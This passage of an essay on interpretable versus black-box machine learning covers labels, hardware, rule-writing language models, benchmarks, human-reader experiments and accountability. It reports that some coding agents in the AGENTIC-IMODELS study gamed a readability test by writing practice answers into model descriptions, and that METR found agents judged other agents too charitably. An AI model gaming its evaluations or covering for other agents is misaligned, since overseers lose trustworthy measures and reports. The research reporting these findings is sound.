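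For small models and simple data, a model's opacity depends on its design as well as the data. OpenAI's sparse transformers had much smaller circuits than dense models that predicted code equally well, and on the heart-disease survey an EBM matched models that nobody can read. But 1a3orn's prediction is about models of all human text, and no readable design has come close to GPT-4 at modeling that.

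Wyeth thinks someone could write a fairly short program for intelligence, but that the program would look like noise after learning and modifying itself. One of his reasons is Legg's theorem. Another is that a perfectly compressed file looks random, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. If understanding is a kind of compression, a mind that understood a great deal would look random from the outside.

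Wyeth calls his argument intuitive speculation, and its compression step has a gap, because a model can be useful without being perfectly compressed. The sparse transformers spread their knowledge over a much wider network than necessary, which made them easier to interpret, but they took far more computation to run.

Wyeth also doubts that a short, elegant learning program would be safe. Its programmers could not read what it became and might be wrong about its real goals. But he expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to lead to safer programs, because people could choose their goals more wisely.

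### Labels

John Wentworth (2022) questions whether the older methods were ever readable. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he describes a small causal model in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make a pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The model looks easy to understand mainly because of its labels, which the calculation never uses. If someone replaced the labels with random letters, the predictions would stay the same, but nobody could tell what the model was about. Wentworth concludes that checking whether a part labelled "tree" represents trees is just as hard in such a model as in a neural network.

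A later reviewer on LessWrong agreed with the main point but thought the title went too far. A model with five unlabelled parameters is easier to work out than one with 5,000, but the difference between a trillion and a quadrillion hardly matters.

Wentworth's argument helps explain why readable methods do best on tables. The label "age" in an EBM is reliable because a hospital recorded each patient's age before anyone trained the model. When a model learns a quantity for itself, as Steerling-8B does with its concepts, someone has to test whether the label is right. Images and text come with very few recorded labels like "age", so almost everything a model trained on them learns needs such a test.

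### Restricting what people may build

Others reply with a rule from security engineering. Engineers restrict how a complex system can be built, because securing an arbitrary finished system is much harder. For example, no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop, but a program is certain to stop if every loop in it repeats a fixed number of times. On this view, researchers should use only training methods that cannot produce models with certain faults.

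This advice is sensible, but it does not show that the restricted models could compete. CRATE's derivation and the sparse transformers' zeros are restrictions of this kind, and both have made models less accurate or made them need much more compute.

The advice also depends on people being able to choose which methods they use. The researchers in the pneumonia project rejected their most accurate model because they could not check it. Even if opaque methods were certain to be more accurate, people could still choose not to use them.

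### The hardware lottery

A method can also win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good or better. Hooker (2020) calls this the "hardware lottery". Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades because ordinary processors ran them slowly. The programming languages LISP and Prolog favoured AI based on explicit symbols and rules, which is usually easier to read.

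Graphics chips changed this. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two Google DeepMind engineers, write on the blog Computer Architecture Today that one neural-network project in 2012 used tens of thousands of processor cores, while AlexNet, an image-recognition network from the same year, needed two graphics chips. Companies then built more chips for multiplying matrices, which gave researchers another reason to use methods based on matrices.

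The engineers worry that researchers now have little chance to test alternatives to deep learning fairly. They also describe the opposite view, which they associate with Sutton, that deep learning won on merit because it improved the most when researchers gave it more computing power.

Several of the cases help to test these explanations:

- **Sparse transformers** are clearly at a disadvantage on current chips, but OpenAI's researchers doubt that even special chips could remove all of the extra cost.
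- **Stockfish's network** ran on the same ordinary processors as the handwritten formula, and still won.
- **Physical weather models** had decades of supercomputer time and programming effort behind them before learned models overtook them on most average scores.
- **EBMs** run quickly on ordinary processors, so current hardware does not hold them back.

Hardware therefore explains some of the difficulty of building readable language models, but not the results in chess or weather forecasting. There may also be good designs that nobody has tried because they would run too slowly on existing hardware, and we cannot tell from past contests how many there are.

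### Language models that write rules

An opaque system can also produce a readable one. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, describe CLIPPER, a program that gets a language model to write a small set of rules:

1. CLIPPER shows the language model up to 100 labelled examples and asks for one rule, written as a short piece of Python code.
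2. It tests the rule on all the training data. If the rule covers positive examples with a total weight of p and negative ones with a total weight of q, the rule gets a score of about ½ ln(p/q). With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, the score is 0.55.
3. It reduces the weight of the examples that the rule got right and increases the weight of those it got wrong, so that the next sample contains more of the unsolved cases. It then asks for another rule.
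4. To make a prediction, CLIPPER adds up the scores of the rules that apply to a case, plus a starting value. The language model plays no part in this step.

The final sets typically have between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the settings. Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER, a 1999 program that builds rules by conventional search. They used tables that included the COMPAS and FICO data. These are average error rates on seven tables, using a version of CLIPPER in which the language model can check how many cases a rule covers:

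| Training examples | CLIPPER, % wrong | SLIPPER, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8 | 26.2 |
| 250 | 23.2 | 23.9 |
| 600 | 22.8 | 22.4 |
| 2,000 | 22.2 | 21.3 |

CLIPPER does better than SLIPPER with little data but worse with more. Another version, which also shows the language model SLIPPER's best single conditions, had lower error than SLIPPER at eight of nine data sizes. William Cohen, one of the researchers, had helped create SLIPPER, so the team had little reason to neglect it.

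The advantage with small tables probably comes from the language model's prior training. When the researchers replaced the names in the tables with meaningless codes, the error on 250 examples rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. These labels helped to build the model, though Wentworth is right that a finished model never uses its labels.

On short texts, such as reviews and possible spam, the gain was much larger. With 750 training examples and the same kind of word-based rules, CLIPPER got 16.4% wrong and SLIPPER got 26.0% wrong. These comparisons are between readable methods, so they do not show how close CLIPPER comes to the best black boxes.

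Kumar and colleagues also mention a practical use for such rules. When METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated a hacking incident involving AI agents, its staff had AI agents help write simple text patterns to sort the messages instead of judging each message directly. METR had found that agents tended to describe other agents' behaviour too charitably, and anyone can inspect a text pattern for that kind of bias.

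### Coding agents that design readable models

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, asked coding agents to invent new types of readable model for predicting numbers. An agent repeatedly edited a program, and each version received scores for accuracy and readability. The accuracy score was its average rank on 65 datasets, scaled from 0 to 1, where lower is better. For readability, a language model read only the printed description of a fitted model and answered questions about it, such as what it would predict for a given input.

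The agents produced 467 models. One of them, HingeEBM, had an accuracy rank of 0.19, close to the 0.16 of the foundation model TabPFN-2.5. The language model correctly answered 71% of a separate set of questions about HingeEBM and 17% of those about TabPFN. On 16 further datasets, another of the new models scored 69% for readability, compared with 49% for an ordinary EBM, and remained competitive in accuracy.

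HingeEBM does not clearly escape the trade-off, because its printed equation is not its full computation. The equation reduces the bends in each curve to a single slope, while the more detailed model makes the predictions. The equation is therefore a post-hoc explanation, and its faithfulness may vary. The questions used artificial data, much of it with simple patterns, where a single slope could be accurate enough to pass. In eight of the ten models that Singh and colleagues examined closely, the agents had designed the description separately from the predictor.

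Some agents cheated more openly by writing the answers to the practice questions into the model's description. Singh and colleagues caught this because those models did much worse on questions the agents had not seen. The readers in all these tests were language models, and the researchers say it is unclear how well people would understand the same descriptions. The accuracy tests were also small, with at most 1,000 rows per dataset.

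### Proofs that a computer can check

AI systems now find mathematical proofs that computers can check, so accepting a proof requires much less trust in the system that found it. The AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a relatively small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones according to fixed rules. People can read and test this program, so it does not matter that nobody can follow the neural network that found the proof.

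People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because a correct proof can prove the wrong thing. A long proof may also establish that a result is true without helping anyone understand why. By contrast, a doctor can understand every rule in a rule list and still not know whether the list will work on next year's patients.

An opaque system can write rule lists and proofs, which people can then use without relying on its judgement every time. White-box and black-box models still compete, but the question becomes which tasks these readable products can do. They are promising for small tables, simple text sorting and mathematics, but not for general conversation. A program that could hold a conversation would need a great many facts, including those about tires, and would be too long to read even if a language model wrote it in very clear code.

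Large Rashomon sets also remain a problem, because a readable rule list does not show why an opaque system selected it over equally accurate models.

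## How a research community should decide: benchmarks, tests of transparency and signs of adoption

Once someone has built a readable model, other researchers have to decide whether to develop it, publish it, fund it or rely on it for real decisions. Some of these choices need much stronger evidence than others.

### Pursuing a method and accepting it

In *Progress and Its Problems*, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan (1977) distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Scientists who accept a theory treat it as if it were true, but they can pursue a theory by spending time developing it without accepting it. Laudan thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems so far, but that they can reasonably pursue a weaker theory if it is solving problems faster than its rivals.

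Accepting a method means relying on it for real work, since a method is neither true nor false. By this standard, CRATE was a reasonable design to pursue in 2024. Within a year its successor almost matched a vision transformer that used similar compute, but that result did not justify putting it in a product.

The rate of progress can also make a new method look more promising than it is, because early gains are usually the easiest. If a new method improves from 60% to 70% in a year while its rival improves from 90% to 92%, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 22, but it may never close.

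In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1977) listed five criteria for choosing between theories: accuracy, consistency (internal and with other accepted theories), scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (leading to new discoveries). He argued that two scientists can agree on the whole list and still choose different theories, because the criteria are vague and often conflict.

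His example was Copernicus's astronomy, which put the sun at the centre but was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it decades later. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, so by that standard neither was simpler. But Copernicus needed fewer circles to explain roughly how the planets move. Simplicity was similarly ambiguous when Stockfish's developers deleted its handwritten evaluation. The change made the program simpler to maintain but harder for a chess player to follow.

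### LeCun's complaint

In 2012 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues submitted a paper to the leading computer-vision conference. It described a network that divides a photograph into regions such as road, building and sky. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, recall that the conference rejected it on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

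LeCun had sent the organisers a letter of complaint, saying he was withdrawing the paper because of the reviews. He pointed out that the network beat all published results on three standard datasets and was much faster than its competitors. He found it incredible that reviewers had faulted the network for learning its own features, when other systems relied on features that people had designed.

Later that year, a network built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet contest. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. For *Neurons spike back* (2018), Cardon, Cointet and Mazières interviewed French computer scientists about this period. One recalled leading vision researchers watching about ten years of careful work being "more or less thrown out the window". Cardon and colleagues write that neural-network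 researchers had introduced a new standard for judging methods, based on how well they predict real data.

The reviewers of LeCun's paper had good reason to ask what the field would learn from it, since fruitfulness is one of Kuhn's criteria, but they answered the question poorly. The results suggested that a program could learn better features than experts could design, which was important for vision researchers to know. Publishing the paper would have helped others pursue the method without requiring anyone to accept it.

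Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake. Within a few years, some vision researchers complained that it had become hard to publish anything that did not use neural networks. A reviewer who rejects a readable design only because it scores a point lower is also treating a decision about whether to pursue an approach as a decision about whether to accept it.

### Fair comparisons

Two methods may differ so much that organisers cannot match their data, computing power, size and tuning effort all at once. KANs, for example, did much better against ordinary networks on formulas when the two were matched on number of parameters than when they were matched on amount of arithmetic. The organisers should therefore match the resources that users will have to provide, and report the others.

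Benchmarks should also compare current interpretable models with current black-box models. Rudin criticises a well-known DARPA diagram that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. Its axes have no numbers, and it isn't based on data. She asks whether it would be fair to compare CART, from 1984, with a deep-learning model from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. She adds that anyone can create an artificial trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it performs worse.

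Supporters of each method should tune it themselves, as the EBM's developers helped to do for TabArena. The measure must not favour one design because of how it works, which was the problem with BLEU. Neither side should see the test data beforehand.

Most benchmarks also fix the dataset, so they don't measure how much a readable model helps people find faults in the data, a benefit Rudin saw in her work on New York's electricity grid. A contest could test this by giving the same raw records to two teams, one building a readable model and the other a black box. Each team would have four weeks to clean the records, choose columns and build its model. The organisers would then test both models once on records from a later period. If readability helps as much as Rudin believes, the team with the readable model should gain more from the four weeks than the other team.

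### Who should set the margin

Someone also has to decide how much accuracy a readable model may lose. In the heart-disease survey, the researchers fixed a margin of 0.005 in AUC before the test. That prevented them from choosing a convenient one later, but it was still their own choice. The developer of a readable model would want a wider margin than the seller of a black box would.

The people who will bear the consequences of errors are a better choice to set the margin. For a cancer test, that means patients and doctors. They might agree to miss up to five more of every 1,000 cancers in return for a model that doctors can check, which gives a margin of half a percentage point in the share of cancers detected. They would need a statistician's advice, because a narrow margin can be almost impossible to test.

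Suppose two models are equally accurate, and in a share d of cases exactly one of them is right. To have an 80% chance of showing that any loss is smaller than the margin m, with the usual 5% risk of passing a model that is worse by m, a test needs about

n = 6.2 × d/m²

cases. If d is 10% and the margin is one percentage point, that is 6,200 cases. With a margin of half a point, it is almost 25,000. Fishtest can simply play more games, but a hospital may not see that many patients with the disease in a decade. Insisting on a tiny margin is therefore an easy way to keep a readable model out.

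Wide margins cause trouble when people use them repeatedly. If each new model may be one point worse than the last accepted one, the fifth replacement could be five points worse than the original. Researchers should compare each new model with the best available model, even if nobody uses that model.

### What average rankings hide

A benchmark with many datasets usually reports an average, but a user often has only one kind of data. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) studied what the average hides in TabArena, a benchmark Tschalzev had helped to create. At the time, it covered 27 models and 51 datasets.

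For each dataset, they found the model with the lowest average error and checked, across repeated splits of the rows, whether it was reliably better than each of the others. If it was, they called it irreplaceable on that dataset. If not, they called it sufficient, along with every model it did not reliably beat.

They also added imaginary models to the ranking. One that came sixth on every dataset took first place in Elo rating. It beat 22 of its 27 rivals on each dataset, a win rate of 81%, while every real model did badly on some datasets, which lowered its average. Another came first on some datasets and last on the rest. Even when it came first on more than half of the datasets, it did not reach the top ten on four of TabArena's five main measures.

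The real results show the same pattern. RealMLP led the ranking at launch because it rarely did badly, but it was never irreplaceable and was sufficient on only two datasets. CatBoost did badly on many datasets but was one of nine models, out of 27, that were irreplaceable on at least one. Tschalzev and colleagues add that someone could copy the best open model, make random changes and get a high average rank without contributing anything new.

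Their categories are less certain than they sound. They acknowledge that a model may count as sufficient only because the test was too weak to detect its deficit. The repeated splits also reuse the same rows, so they are not independent, and the test may find a reliable difference where there is none.

Benchmark organisers could report the number of datasets on which at least one readable model is within a fixed margin of the best model, and describe what those datasets have in common. This is a better way to judge readable models than an Elo rating, because a readable method with a mediocre average could be as good as any other on hospital records and poor on sensor readings.

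### Do people understand a clear model?

A claim that a model is readable needs testing as much as a claim that it is accurate. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that researchers who study neural networks rely too much on intuition about what makes sense to people, and that this has sometimes led to illusory progress.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested such intuitions in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. For some, the model used two facts about each apartment, its floor area and number of bathrooms, and for others it used eight. Half of each group saw the model's weights, and the other half saw only its predictions.

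The simpler model added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. The researchers chose apartments for which both models made the same prediction after rounding, with one exception near the end. Almost any difference in people's answers therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. As expected, those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were much better at guessing its predictions. Their average error was lower than the other groups' by about 0.9 standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals differ. (This and the other effect sizes here are rough conversions of the published test statistics.)

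That understanding did not improve their estimates. People would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model, but those who saw the two weights followed it no more closely than those who saw a black box that used eight facts. Those who saw the weights rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale.

The last apartment was a trap. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms and predicted far too high a price. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The researchers then varied the conditions:

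| Experiment | People | What was different | How much less people corrected the error if they saw the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Real New York prices | 0.2 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People did not have to guess the model's prediction | 0.4 |
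| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message said that the apartment was unusual | No clear difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, a one-line warning removed the difference, which supports this explanation. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights of the eight-fact model had the most information but did worst at guessing its predictions and estimating ordinary prices.

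The participants were members of the public using a linear model of apartment prices, so the result may not apply to doctors who use an EBM every day. The harm was also smaller than the gain in understanding. But the experiments show that seeing how a model works does not automatically help people catch its mistakes.

The researchers did benefit from seeing the weights. They designed the trap after noticing that the model put a large value on bathrooms and ignored the number of bedrooms, which would have been harder to discover in a black box. Readability helped people who had time to study the model for faults, but hindered people who had to price one apartment after another. A test of readability should therefore use the model's intended readers, doing the task they will use it for.

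### Language models as readers

Experiments with human readers are slow, so researchers have begun to use language models as readers instead. Singh and colleagues, whose coding agents designed new readable models, wrote 200 questions for such tests. Some ask which column matters most or what the readable model would predict for a given case. Others ask what input would produce a given prediction.

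Even an ordinary linear regression, which prints its whole equation, scored only 69% on the 157 questions that the researchers had withheld from the coding agents. The reader was GPT-4o, released in 2024, so some of the errors probably reflect its weak arithmetic. Because such scores depend on the reader as well as the model, researchers should repeat the test with each new reader.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the new models were useful by giving them to four AI data analysts working on 13 datasets. The quality of the analyses was 8% to 73% higher than with standard readable tools. GPT-4o graded these analyses too. People may find different models useful than the AI analysts did.

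### Predicting failures and editing parts

A harder test is whether readers can predict where a model will fail. After reading how a sparse transformer counts brackets, OpenAI's researchers predicted that it would make mistakes on long lists. A wrong account of the model would probably have led to a wrong prediction.

The test also needs a control group, because some failures are easy to guess. Suppose people who have read a model name 20 inputs that should make it fail, and it fails on 16 of them. If another group that has only seen the model's outputs gets 15 right, reading the model hardly helped, but if that group gets only six right, reading it helped a lot. The test should also include cases the model got wrong. Rudin complains that researchers tend to show explanations only for images that the model labelled correctly, which gives people false confidence in both the model and the explanation.

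In an editing test, someone predicts the effect of changing one part of the model, then makes the change. This shows directly whether the part matters. A good edit should also leave unrelated predictions unchanged. If deleting an EBM's curve for asthma changes the predicted risk for every asthmatic patient and nobody else, the curve has the effect its label implies.

A successful edit can be misleading evidence of understanding when the developers have trained the model to respond to editing, as Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B. People can also edit a black box through further training, without understanding it. Predicting failures is the stronger test of understanding, and it is the ability an inspector needs when looking for unknown faults. Editing is the better test of whether people can repair a model, which a lender must do to correct an unfair score.

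### What signs of adoption are worth

Few people have time to run such tests themselves, so they look at what others use. These signs differ a great deal in value:

| Sign | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Researchers think the work is worth discussing | Whether they use it or even agree with it |
| Downloads and new code | People are curious enough to try it | Whether they kept using it |
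| Deployment | An organisation trusts it with real work | Whether accuracy, price or law decided the choice |
| Use by competitors | People with a reason to prefer their own method have switched | Whether they switched completely, since firms keep such things secret |

Citations are a poor guide to a method's potential. Cardon and colleagues compared citations of work on neural networks with citations of work on symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Symbolic AI pulled ahead in the 1960s, and neural networks did not clearly overtake it until the mid-1990s. Yet when someone asked LeCun in 2012 whether the winning ImageNet network differed fundamentally from his models of the 1980s, he reportedly answered that they were exactly the same.

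Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton say that deep networks needed far more labelled data and computing power than anyone had in the 1980s. Researchers were right not to accept them then, but no one could tell from those decades of few citations that the networks would succeed once the data and computers arrived.

Downloads are easy to count but also easy to inflate. A program with 10,000 downloads in its first month and 300 users a year later has done worse than one with 1,000 downloads and 400 users a year later. The many KAN implementations released early on were a poor guide to where KANs would work.

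Deployment is stronger evidence, especially if the organisation tested the method first. ECMWF ran learned weather models alongside its physical one for months before it relied on them. Adoption by developers of a rival method is stronger still, because switching is embarrassing and expensive. Systran had sold rule-based translation for decades when it launched a neural system in 2016, and Stockfish's developers switched to a neural network after spending years improving their own formula. No large AI company is known to have replaced its standard transformers with CRATE, KANs or Guide Labs' design. That is a reason not to accept these designs for large language models yet, but a weak reason to stop working on them, since LeCun's networks were once in the same position.

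### Marketing, regulation and habit

Marketing affects the early signs of adoption most. Many people had already tried KANs on images by the time the designers of KANs limited their claims to small scientific problems.

Companies also have a financial reason to keep their models secret. Rudin points out that a firm that charges for each prediction would lose its income if customers could copy the model onto a sheet of paper. The number of courts that buy a secret score is therefore weak evidence that a published one would predict worse.

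Regulation can encourage the adoption of either interpretable or opaque models. A US lender may choose an additive model because the law requires specific reasons for each refusal. Its choice shows that the model is accurate enough for lending, but not that it is the most accurate one available. When regulators authorise an opaque model, hospitals may buy it because it has official approval and a sales team, which a free point score lacks.

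The influence of habit on which models people use is harder to see. Rudin complains that universities train researchers in deep learning but not in interpretable methods, and that standard software offers few good tools for the latter. In a comment on *Not being able to say why you see a 2...*, a post by the statistics blogger Jessica, a reader described estimating the fire risk of electric poles and wires. The reader had started with random forests and boosted trees, then tried logistic regression "just for laffs" and found that it predicted just as well. They planned to recommend it but expected some resistance from their team. Another reader described a start-up with a "cult of deep learning", where people admired methods with long names.

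These are anecdotes, but they suggest that a choice is better evidence of quality if the people who made it had tried the alternative. Ten teams that chose boosted trees after also fitting a readable model and comparing the results provide more evidence than a thousand that use boosted trees because everyone else does.

### Who has to prove what

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A company that sold one anyway would be guilty of a kind of false advertising. To use a black box, the company would have to prove that no interpretable model performs as well.

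No company could meet that burden literally, because it cannot try every possible readable model. A workable version would require the company to document a serious search, using several readable methods and a margin set by someone else. Outsiders could then challenge the result by submitting a better readable model, but they would need access to suitable test data. Researchers could compare COMPAS with a short rule list only because ProPublica had obtained and published the records.

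Rudin admits that a rule applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work. She suggests making up for lost licence fees by paying the developer of a readable model once and then releasing the model to the public. She also accepts that black boxes are useful during development, because their accuracy gives developers a target for a readable model.

Other writers defend well-tested opaque methods. The materials scientist Elizabeth Holm argues in *In Defense of the Black Box* (2019) that black boxes are acceptable when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, when they give the best results, or when they suggest ideas that scientists can then investigate. Her first and third cases hardly conflict with Rudin's rule, which covers only high-stakes decisions. The second doesn't either, if the black box is really better than every readable model.

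The philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, checking a treatment's results can matter more than being able to explain them. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder.

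His argument has good support in medical history. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart-attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which they knew could be fatal. That explanation was easy to understand, but a large trial found in 1989 that the drugs increased deaths, even though they did suppress the irregular beats.

But London's comparison also sets a high standard for black boxes. Regulators now demand trials in which patients take the drug, while many predictive models have only been tested on old records. The neural network for pneumonia would have passed a test on old records and could still have sent asthmatics home. A model may also depend on a local habit, such as printing the word "portable" on some X-rays, whereas a drug is the same substance in every hospital.

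One of Rudin's examples could support either side. During the 2018 California wildfires, a proprietary model from BreezoMeter, which Google was using, rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin says that outsiders will never learn why. London could answer that the developers should have tested the model in heavy smoke, which would have exposed the fault whether or not anyone could interpret the model.

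The philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) goes further in *Against Interpretability*, arguing that the concept is unclear and that people want interpretability mainly as a means to other ends, such as preventing discrimination or justifying a decision, which they can often pursue directly. In the heart-disease survey, separate thresholds for men and women made a black box about as fair as editing the curves made the EBM, which supports her claim that such ends can be pursued directly.

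Direct checks like this work for faults that people already suspect, such as a difference in a model's results for men and women. But nobody in the pneumonia project had planned to check asthmatics until a readable rule revealed the problem. The chance of finding unsuspected faults is the best reason to prefer a readable model when it is as accurate as a black box, even if readability has no value in itself.

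A related defence of black-box models is that people are black boxes too. Geoffrey Hinton has pointed out that nobody can explain exactly how they recognise a handwritten 2. Keith, a colleague whose essay Jessica discusses, answers that people build prediction models to represent part of the world. The world and the human mind may be too complicated to understand, but a model can represent part of them well enough for a purpose and still be understandable.

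Rudin's rule therefore seems right where a readable model comes within the agreed margin, because users lose little accuracy and may discover faults they had not thought to look for. Where the black box is clearly more accurate, refusing it also harms people, and London's standard is better. The developer should then have to show that the black box improves results in actual use, as a drug company must.

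### An invented example

Suppose a team designs Tally, a readable model that adds up 14 curves to predict which hospital patients will soon need intensive care. Four hospitals are considering replacing an opaque model with Tally. Before the test, a panel of doctors and former patients decides that Tally's detection rate for these patients may be at most two percentage points lower than the opaque model's.

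Each model's supporters tune it on the same records. The hospitals then test both on 120,000 later admissions, with each model allowed to raise an alarm for 10% of patients. Of these patients, 6,000 needed intensive care:

| | Patients who needed intensive care | Detected only by the black box | Detected only by Tally | Tally's loss, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four hospitals | 6,000 | 264 | 216 | 0.8 points (0.2 to 1.4) |
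| Three general hospitals | 5,400 | 216 | 204 | 0.2 points (−0.4 to 0.8) |
| Cancer hospital | 600 | 48 | 12 | 6.0 points (3.9 to 8.1) |

Tally passes overall because the whole interval is below two points. But the average doesn't show its serious failure at the cancer hospital, where it misses 36 more patients out of 600.

The hospitals also test whether people can understand Tally. Engineers who have studied its curves predict 30 kinds of patient for whom it will fail, and are right about 24. Engineers who have seen only its outputs also predict 30, but are right about 11, so the curves help engineers find faults. On the wards, however, nurses who see the curves override 40% of Tally's worst mistakes, while those who see only the score override 52%. When a message warns them that a patient is unusual, both groups override about 60%. The hospitals decide to give engineers the curves and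 to show nurses the score and the warning, with the curves available on request.

Tally has 9,000 downloads and 40 citations, but the hospitals give these little weight because they now have better evidence of their own. They care more that the company selling the opaque model has started using Tally in another of its products. They ask whether the company compared the two models first or only wanted to satisfy a regulator.

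The three general hospitals should accept Tally. To keep them as customers, the seller of the black box has to show a benefit larger than the margin. The cancer hospital should keep the black box for now, provided a trial on its wards shows that the alarms help patients.

Tally's designers still have good reason to pursue a version for cancer patients. Among these patients, the first version's miss rate was 11 percentage points higher than the black box's, and that gap has since nearly halved. The engineers' list of failures includes patients who have recently had chemotherapy, which none of the 14 curves covers. The designers can add a column for recent chemotherapy and test the new version on patients admitted after they finish it.
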